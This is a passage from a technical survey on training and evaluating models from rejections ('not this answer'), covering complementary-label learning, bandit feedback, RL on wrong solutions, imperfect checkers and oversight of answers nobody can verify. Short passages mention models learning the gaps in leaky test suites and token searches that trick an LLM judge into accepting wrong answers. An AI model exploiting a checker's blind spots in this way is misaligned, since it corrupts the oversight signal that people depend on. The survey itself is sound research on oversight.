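Training depends on how much less often the supervisor rejects the right answer than any particular wrong one. This difference is (1 − Ke)/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers and e is the rate of false rejections. Errors therefore multiply the training signal by 1 − Ke, just as they do measured differences in accuracy. With ten answers and 3.9% false rejections, the factor is 0.61. Van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound implies that the learner then needs at least 1.6 times as many rejections as it would without errors.

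Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, show how quickly a network can deteriorate. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with the negative learning loss and simulated false rejections:

| Share of false rejections | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2% | 68.5% |
| 5% | 38.7% |
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 25% | 1.2% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the supervisor rejects the right answer 10% of the time, which is 1/K, the rejections contain no information about the answer. At 25%, the supervisor rejects the right answer three times as often as any particular wrong one, and the network learns to avoid the right answer.

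### Estimating the matrix from a few known answers

Forward correction can account for both false rejections and preferences, because the diagonal of T holds the false-rejection rates and the other entries hold the preferences. Yu and colleagues estimate T from anchor points, which are examples whose correct answer is certain. If an example certainly belongs to class j, the probability that the supervisor rejects answer k is T_jk. The learner can therefore train a model to predict rejections, apply it to the anchor points for class j, and use the predicted probabilities to estimate row j of T.

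Estimating false-rejection rates by counting rejections on the anchor points would take many more anchor points. If the false-rejection rate is 3.9%, there is an 82% chance that five examples of a class will include no false rejections. A trained model can also use information from similar examples, but its estimates of such small probabilities may be poor.

In *CLImage*, a good matrix improved forward correction on all four human-labelled collections, although by only 3 points on CIFAR-10. Using the same matrix in the unbiased estimator with gradient ascent lowered accuracy on three of the four, probably because inverting the matrix magnifies noise.

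Even for forward correction, the gain on CIFAR-10 depended on stopping training at the right time. In a separate run, the version with the measured matrix peaked at 38.9% but ended training at 28.9%. The version with the uniform matrix peaked at 36.8% and ended at 34.1%. Without right answers to identify the peak, the uniform matrix was the safer choice, even though it was wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that blending the two matrices reduced the overfitting.

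With the measured matrix, collecting all three human rejections per image also raised the best accuracy from 38.9% to 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.3% to 24.2% on CIFAR-20.

A supervisor who cannot answer any questions has no anchor points. Easy questions might supply some, but specialists probably make fewer false rejections on those than on the hard questions that matter. A matrix estimated from easy questions would then understate the rate of false rejections on hard ones.

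### Losses that tolerate errors

Robust losses limit how much any one label can influence training. Mean absolute error adds up the differences between the predicted and target probabilities, so the loss on one example cannot exceed 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. Ishiguro and colleagues adapted mean absolute error and four other losses to learn from rejections.

Wang and colleagues compared mean absolute error, used as a training loss, with forward correction on CIFAR-10. When they added random false rejections to uniform ones at the human error rate, mean absolute error gave 41.3% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for forward correction with the uniform matrix. On the human rejections, its accuracy was only about 20%, well below that of forward correction. With 20 classes, it did little better than guessing.

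Robust losses therefore helped with random errors but not with the errors people made. Human mistakes probably cluster on ambiguous images, where people make the same error on similar examples, so the errors don't cancel out. Specialists' mistakes could cluster too, for example on diseases at the border between two fields. The researchers also gave these losses the measured matrix, so even these tests relied on the right answers.

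### Letting some answers come up more often

A milder departure from the uniform assumption lets some specialists review more records than others. Suppose a cardiologist reviews a random 40% of all patient records and a neurologist a random 10%. "Not heart disease" will then be far more common than "not neurological disease", but each specialist's rejections are still a random sample of the patients without the disease she checks for.

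This is the selected-completely-at-random setting in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2024). For each answer k, every example for which k is wrong has the same chance of receiving the rejection "not k". The chance can differ between answers, but it cannot depend on the example or on which other answer is right. An example can receive between 0 and K−1 rejections.

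Write π_k for the share of examples whose correct answer is k, ρ_k for the share that carry the rejection "not k", and L_k for the loss if k were correct. The risk is then the sum over all K answers of

ρ_k × E[L_k | k rejected] + (1−ρ_k) × E[L_k | k not rejected] − (1−π_k) × E[L_k | k rejected]

The first two terms add up to the average of L_k over all examples. The third subtracts the part from examples where k is wrong. Those examples are a fraction 1−π_k of the data, and the rejected examples are a representative sample of them. This leaves the loss on examples where k is right.

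The formula needs the shares π_k, but no transition matrix or examples with known answers. A hospital that doesn't know how common each disease is can estimate the shares from the rejections and the remaining records, provided that some kinds of record occur among patients without a disease but almost never among patients with it. This condition is mild, and a supervisor without answers could plausibly meet it. But large errors in the shares reduce accuracy.

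The method, SCARCE, was the most accurate in 39 of 40 tests with simulated rejections, in which Wang and colleagues supplied the true shares. They also tested it on the human CIFAR rejections, using all three per image. With a ResNet, its accuracy was 42.0% on 10 classes and 20.1% on 20, compared with 26.4% and 6.7% for PRODEN, the standard method for candidate sets. PRODEN treats every rejection as certain, but if the workers' errors were independent, about 11% of the 10-class images would have at least one false rejection among their three.

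SCARCE doesn't allow for false rejections either, since it assumes that only examples for which k is wrong can receive "not k". It also cannot represent a worker who rules out animals when she sees a vehicle, which explains why it failed on BICL's deliberately concentrated rejections. If every example carries exactly one rejection, the setting reduces to the uniform assumption, by the same argument as for proper candidate sets. SCARCE suits specialists with unequal workloads who see random cases, but not supervisors who choose what to reject. In their 2026 overview, Wang and colleagues still say that uniform rejections and labelled data for estimating T are both often unavailable in practice.

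### Finding the false rejections

Another approach is to look for the false rejections themselves. Each one is useful once found, because "not a frog" on a picture of a frog names the right answer. CAVA, the method that Mai and colleagues published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. A fixed network converts each image into a list of features.
2. The method compares each training image with a small set of correctly labelled images and estimates how likely each class is.
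3. If the rejected class is the most likely one, the method flags the rejection as false.
4. The user discards the flagged rejections or trains on them as ordinary labels.

Existing tools for finding bad training data fail on rejections because they treat "not a frog" as if it were "frog". Mai and colleagues prove that one such tool gets no information from the labels when the error rate is 1/K. At lower error rates, such as those in the human-labelled datasets, it tends to rate false rejections as the most trustworthy data.

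A correct rejection gets flagged only if the comparison in step 2 picks a wrong class and that class happens to be the rejected one. If the comparison is wrong for a share h of images and the other errors are random, the share of flags that are right is

e(1−h) / [e(1−h) + (1−e)h/(K−1)]

With ten classes, e = 3.9% and h = 10%, about 77% of the flags are right, although only one rejection in 26 is false.

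The table shows the results on the human CIFAR rejections, with 2,000 correctly labelled images and one rejection per image. CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. Without cleaning, accuracy was 42.4% with 10 classes and 7.7% with 20.

| Source of the features | Classes | Flags that were right | False rejections found | Accuracy after discarding | Accuracy after reuse |
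|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true labels | 10 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| CLIP | 10 | 87.1% | 86.4% | 77.9% | 81.8% |
| Network trained on the 2,000 images | 10 | 52.9% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 72.5% |
| Network trained on the true labels | 20 | 96.0% | 87.9% | 10.3% | 48.9% |
| CLIP | 20 | 75.4% | 59.6% | 8.5% | 41.7% |
| Network trained on the 2,000 images | 20 | 28.7% | 32.6% | 8.6% | 34.1% |

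The first row for each number of classes is an upper limit, as Mai and colleagues acknowledge, because that network had already been given the right answer to every training image. With ten classes, the other rows are still impressive. Discarding good rejections by mistake does little harm, so even a checker whose flags are right only half the time raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

With 20 classes, discarding false rejections hardly helped. In one test the method removed nearly all of them, but negative learning, which assumes uniform rejections, still reached only 13.4%. Forward correction with the measured matrix reached 34.9%. This confirms that the workers' preferences mattered with 20 classes, contrary to the conclusion in *CLImage*.

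For oversight, the most important comparison is with using the 2,000 correct labels directly. An ordinary classifier trained from scratch on them reached 71.5% with 10 classes and 43.1% with 20. CAVA with CLIP features was 10 points better on the first task and slightly worse on the second. Mai and colleagues report a much larger advantage, but their simulated supervisor rejected the right answer for 25% of the images, and the method turns most of those errors into ordinary labels.

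The checker was also better at the task than the classifiers it helped to train. With CLIP features, its estimated accuracy was about 90% with 10 classes and 71% with 20, compared with 82% and 42% for the final classifiers. Anyone with features that good could answer the questions with the checker and skip the rejections. For questions that neither people nor existing models can answer, there would be no correctly labelled set from which to build such a checker. Random questions are more practical there, because they keep false rejections rare and the number of confirmations gives a rough measure of how many remain.

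## Training language models on rejections of their own answers

Most answers picked at random are ones a language model would never give, so developers usually let the model answer first and then tell it only whether that answer was right. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who learns what the chosen slot machine pays but not what the others would have paid. Hutton, Melrod and Shao note in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) that a "no" is still a complementary label. But the supervisor can now reject only answers the model gives, so the uniform assumption fails.

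Suppose that among patients with similar records, 70% have an infection and 10% each have heart disease, cancer or a neurological disease. A supervisor who rejects one wrong disease per patient, chosen uniformly at random, would reject infection for 10% of the patients and each of the other diseases for 30%. Suppose instead that the model diagnoses the patients, naming each disease as often as it occurs, and the supervisor rejects its wrong diagnoses. The model diagnoses infection in 70% of the patients and is wrong in 30% of those cases, so the supervisor rejects infection for 21% of the patients. It diagnoses each of the other diseases in 10% of the patients and is wrong in 90% of those cases, so the supervisor rejects each of them for 9%. Infection is the most likely answer but is now rejected most often, so a learner that assumed uniform rejection would rank it last.

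Dividing each figure by how often the model gave that answer recovers the true chance of being wrong, 30% for infection and 90% for each of the others. This correction, called importance weighting, is very noisy for rare answers. If the model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries, a single rejection of it gets a weight of 1,000.

A second difficulty with free text is that a written solution can take too many forms to list, so formulas that multiply by K−1 lose their meaning. The model learns almost nothing from ruling out one exact text unless it generalises to similar texts. More than one text may also be correct.

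### The cost of yes-or-no feedback

Research on bandit feedback often counts the mistakes a learner makes as it learns. Suppose each question has K possible answers and one of a million classifiers is always right. In each round, the learner gives the most common answer among the classifiers not yet ruled out. At least 1/K of them give that answer, so a "no" eliminates at least that share. The learner therefore makes at most 48 mistakes if K is 4 and at most 1,374 if K is 100. If the supervisor revealed the correct answer after every mistake, each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining classifiers, and the limit would be 19 for any K.

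*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) extends this comparison to infinitely many classifiers. If one of them is perfect, yes-or-no feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8K log K. If none is perfect, the factor is roughly √K and applies to the number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier.

With yes-or-no feedback, a learner sometimes can't avoid making more mistakes by a factor close to K, the number of possible answers. Suppose the answers to different questions are unrelated. A learner that sees the correct answer after each mistake gets each question wrong at most once. With yes-or-no feedback, it has to try the answers one by one, which takes (K−1)/2 wrong guesses per question on average. According to *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024), earlier work had found cases in which the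 extra factor of log K is also unavoidable for learners that don't randomise. The paper proves a similar result for learners that do.

The price can nearly vanish when there are few classifiers to choose from. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, show that with M classifiers and T rounds, the number of extra mistakes is about the smaller of

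M + √T and √(K × T × log M)

When the learner sees full answers, it makes about √T extra mistakes over T rounds, ignoring logarithms. With 100 possible answers and a million rounds, that is about 1,000 extra mistakes. When feedback only rules answers out, the figure is about 1,050 for a collection of 50 classifiers and about 10,000 for a very large collection. A neural network can represent far more than 50 classifiers, so the larger figure is more relevant to language models.

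Mistakes during training may not matter if only the final classifier's accuracy counts. In that case, guessing at random takes a number of examples proportional to K/ε², where ε is the permitted excess error. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) shows that a learner can do better when choosing from a finite list of classifiers. According to Hutton and colleagues' summary, the number of examples grows with poly(K) + 1/ε², where poly(K) is some power of K. When ε is very small, the second term dominates and K hardly matters. Uniform rejections always multiply the number of examples needed by at least K−1, so letting the learner test its own best guesses can take far fewer examples than asking random questions.

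When one classifier is perfect, the cost depends on how many answers are still plausible. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, replace random guessing with a method called ListCascade:

1. The learner guesses at random among all K answers, and the confirmed guesses teach it to produce a list of about K/2 candidates for each example.
2. It then guesses only within that list, so a larger share of its guesses are right, and it learns to produce a list half as long.
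3. It repeats this until one candidate remains.

A theorem shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can succeed with fewer examples. The number required depends on a sum that counts, for each example, the wrong answers that the other examples cannot help to exclude. If there are 100 diseases but each patient's record leaves only three plausible, a patient adds 2 to the sum instead of 99. Pretraining similarly narrows the options, since a pretrained language model already assigns very low probability to most possible texts, but the theorem doesn't cover such models.

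### Unlimited answers and several right ones

Learning can be possible even when there are infinitely many possible answers. If a learner has only two classifiers to choose from and one is perfect, a single "no" to the other's answer identifies it. But if any of infinitely many answers could be right for a given question, the learner could keep guessing for ever. The Bandit Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that doesn't randomise. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023) proves that learning is possible exactly when this number is finite, even with unlimited answers.

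Several right answers are also manageable if their number is limited. Daniely and Halbertal's bounds allow for them, and so do those of Erez and colleagues if the number of right answers doesn't grow with K. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback. The supervisor can reveal all the right answers, show one of them, or say whether the learner's own answer is right. If the list of possible answers is finite, anything learnable from seeing all the right answers is also learnable from the yes-or-no replies, although the paper's guarantee requires about K times as many examples.

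Being told "no" can be more useful to a learner than being shown a right answer. Suppose there are three possible answers and two kinds of task. In the first kind, answer 1 is always right, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second kind, 2 and 3 are always right and 1 is always wrong. A learner that tries answer 1 once knows which kind of task it has. After a "yes" it can always answer 1, and after a "no" it can always answer 2. But if a teacher demonstrates right answers and never chooses 1, the learner cannot tell the two kinds apart and may never learn which of 2 and 3 is right on a new question.

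Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, study the case where the learner sees one acceptable answer but never learns whether its own was acceptable. Seeing the answer 0 doesn't rule out a classifier that always outputs 1, because both answers may be acceptable. Shao and colleagues prove that the learner can keep making mistakes at a constant rate even when choosing between only two classifiers, unless the acceptable answers are exactly those that some fixed group of classifiers would give. This is a concern for language models because ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers provides the same kind of information. A supervisor who can judge the model's own text avoids the problem, even if she can only say that it is wrong.

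These results still assume that the number of right answers is bounded. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without a bound, no dimension of the usual kind can separate learnable tasks from unlearnable ones when the supervisor shows all the right answers or just one. The number of right answers to an essay question has no such bound, so the theory offers little guidance on how many rejections a model would need to learn to write good essays.

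### What a rejection does to the model's probabilities

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_v = e^(z_v) / (sum of e^(z_u) over all u)

The same formula can describe a choice between whole answers. Suppose the supervisor rejects answer y, and training takes a small step to reduce p_y. The derivative of p_y is p_y(1 − p_y) with respect to the score of y and −p_y × p_v with respect to the score of another answer v. Apart from the learning rate, the step therefore changes the scores by

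- −p_y × (1 − p_y) for the rejected answer
- +p_y × p_v for every other answer v.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive these formulas for tokens. The scores of the other answers rise in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them, so those probabilities determine where the probability removed from the rejected answer goes.

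Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the supervisor rejects the first. If the rejection shows only that this answer is wrong, the sensible response is to remove it and rescale the rest to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A small training step also shifts probability to the other answers, but it favours the most likely remaining answer. The second answer receives about 72% of the freed probability, the third 23% and the fourth 5%.

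This bias builds up over many steps. If training keeps lowering the first answer's probability until it reaches 0.05, the other three end up at about 0.75, 0.16 and 0.04, whereas rescaling would give 0.57, 0.285 and 0.095. If the fourth answer was the right one, training has made the right answer slightly less likely.

In practice the model keeps answering, so its later wrong answers can be rejected too. When the model samples fresh answers and the supervisor rejects every wrong one, the average change in the right answer's score is p(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. This is 0.21 if p is 0.3, about 0.05 if p is 0.05, and about 0.001 if p is 0.001. Rejections therefore help most when the model already gives the right answer some probability, and they cannot lead the model to the right answer if that probability is zero.

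Other losses change the scores in the same direction but by different amounts. The table compares reducing the probability of the rejected answer with two alternatives, the negative learning loss and the logarithm of that probability.

| Quantity that training reduces | Change in the rejected answer's score | Change in another answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| p_y | −p_y(1 − p_y) | p_y × p_v |
| −log(1 − p_y), negative learning | −p_y | p_y × p_v/(1 − p_y) |
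| log p_y | −(1 − p_y) | p_v |

When the model is almost certain of a wrong answer, only negative learning corrects it strongly. When the wrong answer is already very unlikely, the first two losses have almost no effect on it, but the third keeps pushing its probability down at nearly full strength. With a fixed set of rejected texts, the third loss has no lower limit, and training can damage the rest of the model while suppressing texts it would no longer write.

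Sampling fresh answers reduces this danger, because the model seldom produces unlikely answers and so seldom has them rejected. For the same reason, the model learns little from implausible errors. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses are much more useful for training than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

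### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues tested how far a language model can improve from rejections alone. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and training raises or lowers the probability of the whole text accordingly. The experiment worked as follows:

1. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH collection.
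2. A program compared each final answer with the known correct answer.
3. One version of the model trained only on the right solutions and another only on the wrong ones. Two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, used both.
4. The researchers measured Pass@k, the share of test problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised for mathematics. AIME 2025 is a harder competition. The last row shows Zhu and colleagues' compromise, which trains on both right and wrong solutions but gives the right ones a tenth of the weight.

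| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Mostly wrong solutions | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong solutions alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO. It also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, whereas training only on right ones lowered accuracy at 256 attempts by almost six points. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less informative because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

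The model solved 96.9% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts both before and after training on rejections. Training made correct solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve, which fits the softmax analysis. Results from a second model, Qwen3-4B, suggest the same. It can reason at length before answering, but the researchers trained it with this mode off. Training on wrong solutions raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it already reached with the mode on.

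It is harder to explain why the two kinds of training differed at all. The probability of a wrong answer is one minus the probability of a right one, so reducing the first is the same as raising the second. With unlimited fresh samples, the two average gradients would be identical. The difference must come from the approximations, such as using eight samples per problem, averaging over tokens and updating several times on each batch. Chance may also play a part. If the model happens to sample one of two equally good solutions more often, rewarding right answers makes that solution more common still, and the other can disappear. Penalising wrong answers doesn't have this effect.

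Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong solutions alone, but not when they included right solutions at a tenth of the weight. They tested only Qwen models and didn't run a comparison with random rewards. Both limitations matter because even random rewards can produce large gains on MATH problems through a quirk of GRPO, according to work cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026).

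*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) generalizes from these results. It argues that negative feedback is enough because pretraining supplies the alternatives, and that errors are easier to specify than good responses because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses vary continuously. The first claim agrees with the gradient formula. The second may hold for a list of forbidden behaviours, but a mathematics problem with one right answer has more possible errors than anyone could list.

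The experiment's main limitation for oversight is that the checking program had access to the correct answers. It caught every wrong final answer, so any solution that the training did not penalize had a correct one. A cardiologist who can only rule out heart disease would miss other wrong diagnoses.

### When the checker does not know the answer

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study checkers that are closer to such a supervisor. A failed software test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes a few tests may still have faults. They therefore trust the rejections and treat everything else as unlabelled. Their method, NOPO, works as follows:

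1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the checker rejects some of them.
2. Training lowers the probability of each rejected answer, and the pressure fades as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model.
3. The size of the step is multiplied by the share of the group that the checker did not reject.

The second step comes from negative preference optimisation, a method for making models unlearn unwanted text. With its strength parameter set to 1, the pressure on the logarithm of the answer's probability starts at 1, then falls to 0.67 when the probability has halved and 0.18 when it is a tenth of its starting value. This weakening removes the main fault of the plain logarithm.

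The third step deals with questions on which every answer fails. Xu and colleagues point out that rejections don't specify where the probability should go, so the model may move from one kind of failure to another. NOPO gives these questions zero weight, and the model learns nothing from them. The method is therefore not entirely negative-only, since the number of unrejected answers controls how much the model learns. It also skips the hardest questions, where oversight often matters most.

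The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B. The first three rows are programming tasks with a few public tests. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and the checker verifies only the format and some of the constraints. For OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model looks for errors in its own solutions. The last four columns give the share of problems solved within 16 attempts. "Mostly wrong solutions" refers to Zhu and colleagues' weighted method. All figures are percentages.

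| Task | Wrong answers rejected | Share of unrejected answers that were wrong | Before training | GRPO | Mostly wrong solutions | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 87.9 | 64.5 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.2 | 24.0 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| CodeContests | 91.3 | 20.7 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 34.8 | 73.0 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 46.3 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

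NOPO did best on all five tasks, and its average was about four points above GRPO's. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B, except that GRPO was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. The rejections were always correct in the first four tasks, because the checks test conditions that any right answer must satisfy. When the model checked its own solutions, about 4% of its rejections were false.

These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can learn from a checker that can only reject. But measuring success within 16 attempts favours such methods, since Zhu and colleagues found that training on right solutions does the most harm when the model gets many attempts. Someone who needs one reliable answer would care more about the first attempt. The gain was also only 1.5 points on OlympiadBench, where the checker was weakest.

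The rejections can come from the model itself. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) trains models to find the right place to click on a screen. The method samples several predictions, takes the one in which the model is most confident as a provisional answer, and scores the others by their distance from it. One variant learns only from the predictions with poor scores. The approach relies on the model already being roughly right, so it offers no protection when the model is confidently wrong.

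### Correcting for a checker's mistakes

Real checkers make both kinds of error, rejecting some right answers and accepting some wrong ones. Let f be the share of right answers that the checker rejects and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the model's accuracy is A, the checker accepts a share

(1 − q) + (q − f) × A

of its answers. Training that raises this share also raises A as long as q is greater than f. The difference q − f is Youden's J, which also determines the precision of accuracy estimates. For a checker that never rejects a right answer, J is simply the share of wrong answers it catches.

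*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that the sign of J determines whether training succeeds. If J is positive, errors mostly slow learning down, and more computing power can make up for them. If J is zero or negative, more training either fails to improve the model or makes it worse. The paper also finds that accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting right ones, even when J is the same.

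If the error rates are known, developers can correct the rewards. Backward correction works like the rewritten losses for single rejections. It replaces a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection with

(reward − (1 − q)) / (q − f)

Right answers then get an average reward of 1, and wrong answers get an average of 0. For example, if a checker catches 12.5% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one, an accepted answer gets 1 and a rejected one gets −7. A wrong answer therefore gets 1 seven times in eight and −7 one time in eight, so its reward is noisy even though it averages zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, notes that this noise grows as J shrinks.

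Applying this correction to the rewards makes no difference in GRPO if the error rates are the same for every answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any fixed shift and scaling.

Forward correction needs only f, the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. One way to apply it is to give accepted answers a reward of f and rejected answers a reward of −(1 − f). A right answer then gets zero on average, and a wrong answer gets −(q − f), where q is the rate at which the checker rejects wrong answers. If the checker never rejects a right answer, f is zero, so accepted answers get zero and rejected answers get −1. This is the same as training on rejections alone, so that method is the natural one for a supervisor whose rejections are reliable, even if she misses many errors.

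*Checking the Checkers* estimates f by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, more careful checker. In an experiment where the first checker rejected right answers because of their format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. TinyV, a related method, uses a small language model to review every rejection. The method added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made training steps 6% slower.

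All these corrections assume that mistakes are unrelated to what the model does. Forward correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes a similar objection to studies that find training robust to errors. Those studies corrupt rewards at random, whereas a real set of software tests has gaps in particular places, which a model can learn.

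The other option is to improve the checker. One team cited in *Checking the Checkers* searched for tokens that led a language-model judge to accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to resist them. The average number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42, and training no longer collapsed in any of the eight runs where it had collapsed before. But a new search found other tokens that led the improved judges to accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

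### Searching for better agents

Yin and colleagues avoid the problem of model-chosen rejections by keeping the fixed list of K answers and the random questions. They leave the language model unchanged and use a search program to write many agents, which are procedures that call a language model several times. The program keeps the agents that score best on questions that each have one known wrong answer. They use two existing search systems, ADAS and AFlow, and replace the usual accuracy score with one based on rejections.

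For multiple-choice mathematics and medical abstracts, the search used 120 questions to score the agents and 800 others to test the winner. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it used 88 for scoring and 458 for testing. As in their accuracy tests, the researchers generated the rejections from known answers.

Yin and colleagues ran each search with two scores: the share of rejections the agent avoided and the accuracy estimate calculated from that share. The table gives the winners' test accuracy.

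| Questions | ADAS, share avoided | ADAS, estimated accuracy | AFlow, share avoided | AFlow, estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

The main comparison includes only the better of the two variants for each system. In that comparison, ADAS and AFlow beat all the manually designed agents on all three sets of questions. The best agents also had sensible structures. For the medical abstracts, ADAS produced an agent that lists the main medical principles in the text and then classifies it, while AFlow's agent writes a review, proposes several answers and picks the most consistent one.

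Reporting the better variant makes the method look more dependable than it is. Without an answer key, a user would have to choose a score in advance, and with ADAS the wrong choice would have lowered the result by 4 to 6 points. Both scores rank any set of agents in the same order, because converting the share avoided into an accuracy estimate multiplies both the noise and the real differences between agents by K−1. The gap must therefore come from chance differences between searches, or from search steps that depend on the size of a score and not just the ranking. Yin and colleagues instead attribute it to the accuracy estimate's greater variance, which is (K−1)² times that of the share avoided.

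Chance could easily explain this. With one rejection per question, the standard error of an agent's estimated accuracy is about 12 points on the 88 GPQA questions, 10 on the medical abstracts and 6 or 7 on the mathematics problems. On samples this small, an agent will often win by luck. The winners may have beaten the manual designs mainly because the search programs write good agents, whatever score guides them. Yin and colleagues would need to repeat the searches with random scores and with correct answers, and report every variant, to find out how much the rejections contributed.

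## Wrong answers that supervisors fail to reject

When a supervisor reviews an AI system's own answers, the ones she lets through include both right answers and errors she missed. Her rejections can guide the system away from all its errors only if she has some chance of rejecting each wrong answer it might give, a requirement called the coverage condition.

### Errors that leave no trace

An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose patients with a certain kind of record all have the same disease, which is an infection in one possible world and an autoimmune disease in another. In each world, the supervisor never rejects the right diagnosis and never notices that the other one is wrong. She treats all other answers the same way in both worlds, so her rejections can't show which disease the patients have.

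1. In both worlds she never rejects "infection" or "autoimmune disease", so any series of reviews is equally likely in either.
2. The learner sees only the reviews, so it settles on "infection" with the same probability p in both worlds.
3. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other. These add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

More data cannot help, because the argument holds for any number of reviews. If such patients make up 10% of all cases, the learner's expected error rate is at least 5% in one of the worlds. With candidate sets, the same problem corresponds to an ambiguity degree of 1.

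Information about which errors the supervisor can catch may help the learner. Suppose she would sometimes reject "infection" when it is wrong. A long run of accepted "infection" answers is then evidence that infection is right, even if she would never catch the opposite mistake. But developers would have to know which errors she can recognise, and that is hard to establish for questions that nobody can answer.

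If every answer has a reliable specialist, the random questions in Yin and colleagues' design satisfy the condition, because even the most convincing wrong option comes up as often as any other. Free text has no list of possible errors to divide among specialists, so coverage depends on which errors the supervisor happens to notice.

### What a rejection rate says about accuracy

The calculation below does not come from a published study. It applies the epidemiologists' correction for imperfect tests to a supervisor who reviews a system's own answers. Let A be the system's accuracy, r the catch rate and f the probability that the supervisor rejects a right answer. The share of answers she rejects is then

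s = A × f + (1 − A) × r

and solving for A gives

A = (r − s)/(r − f)

The table shows the accuracy that different rejection rates imply when f is 5%.

| Share of answers rejected | Catch rate 40% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| 20% | 57% | 73% | 82% |
| 30% | 29% | 55% | 71% |

If the supervisor rejects 20% of the answers, the system could be right 57% or 82% of the time, depending on the share of errors she catches (r). Reviewing more answers gives a more precise estimate of the rejection rate (s) but does not help estimate r.

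If r is unknown and f is zero, the rejections give only an upper bound on accuracy. Every rejected answer is wrong, so accuracy is at most 1 − s, or 80% in this example. It could be as low as zero, if every answer is wrong and she catches a fifth of them. If f is also unknown, the rejections don't give even an upper bound, because every rejected answer might be correct.

### How often people catch wrong answers

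One way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, if experts rejected 20% of a system's answers, about 71% of its answers would be correct. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a system's own, so the catch rate may not be the same for both.

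Four other studies recorded people's answers with and without an AI system's help:

- Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks and combined them into committees of three. The help was either a list of candidate answers with reasons or a breakdown of the task into smaller parts, most of them already filled in on the set they checked.
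- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with citations and let them revise.
- Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after a conversation with an AI advisor, which argued for a randomly assigned side.
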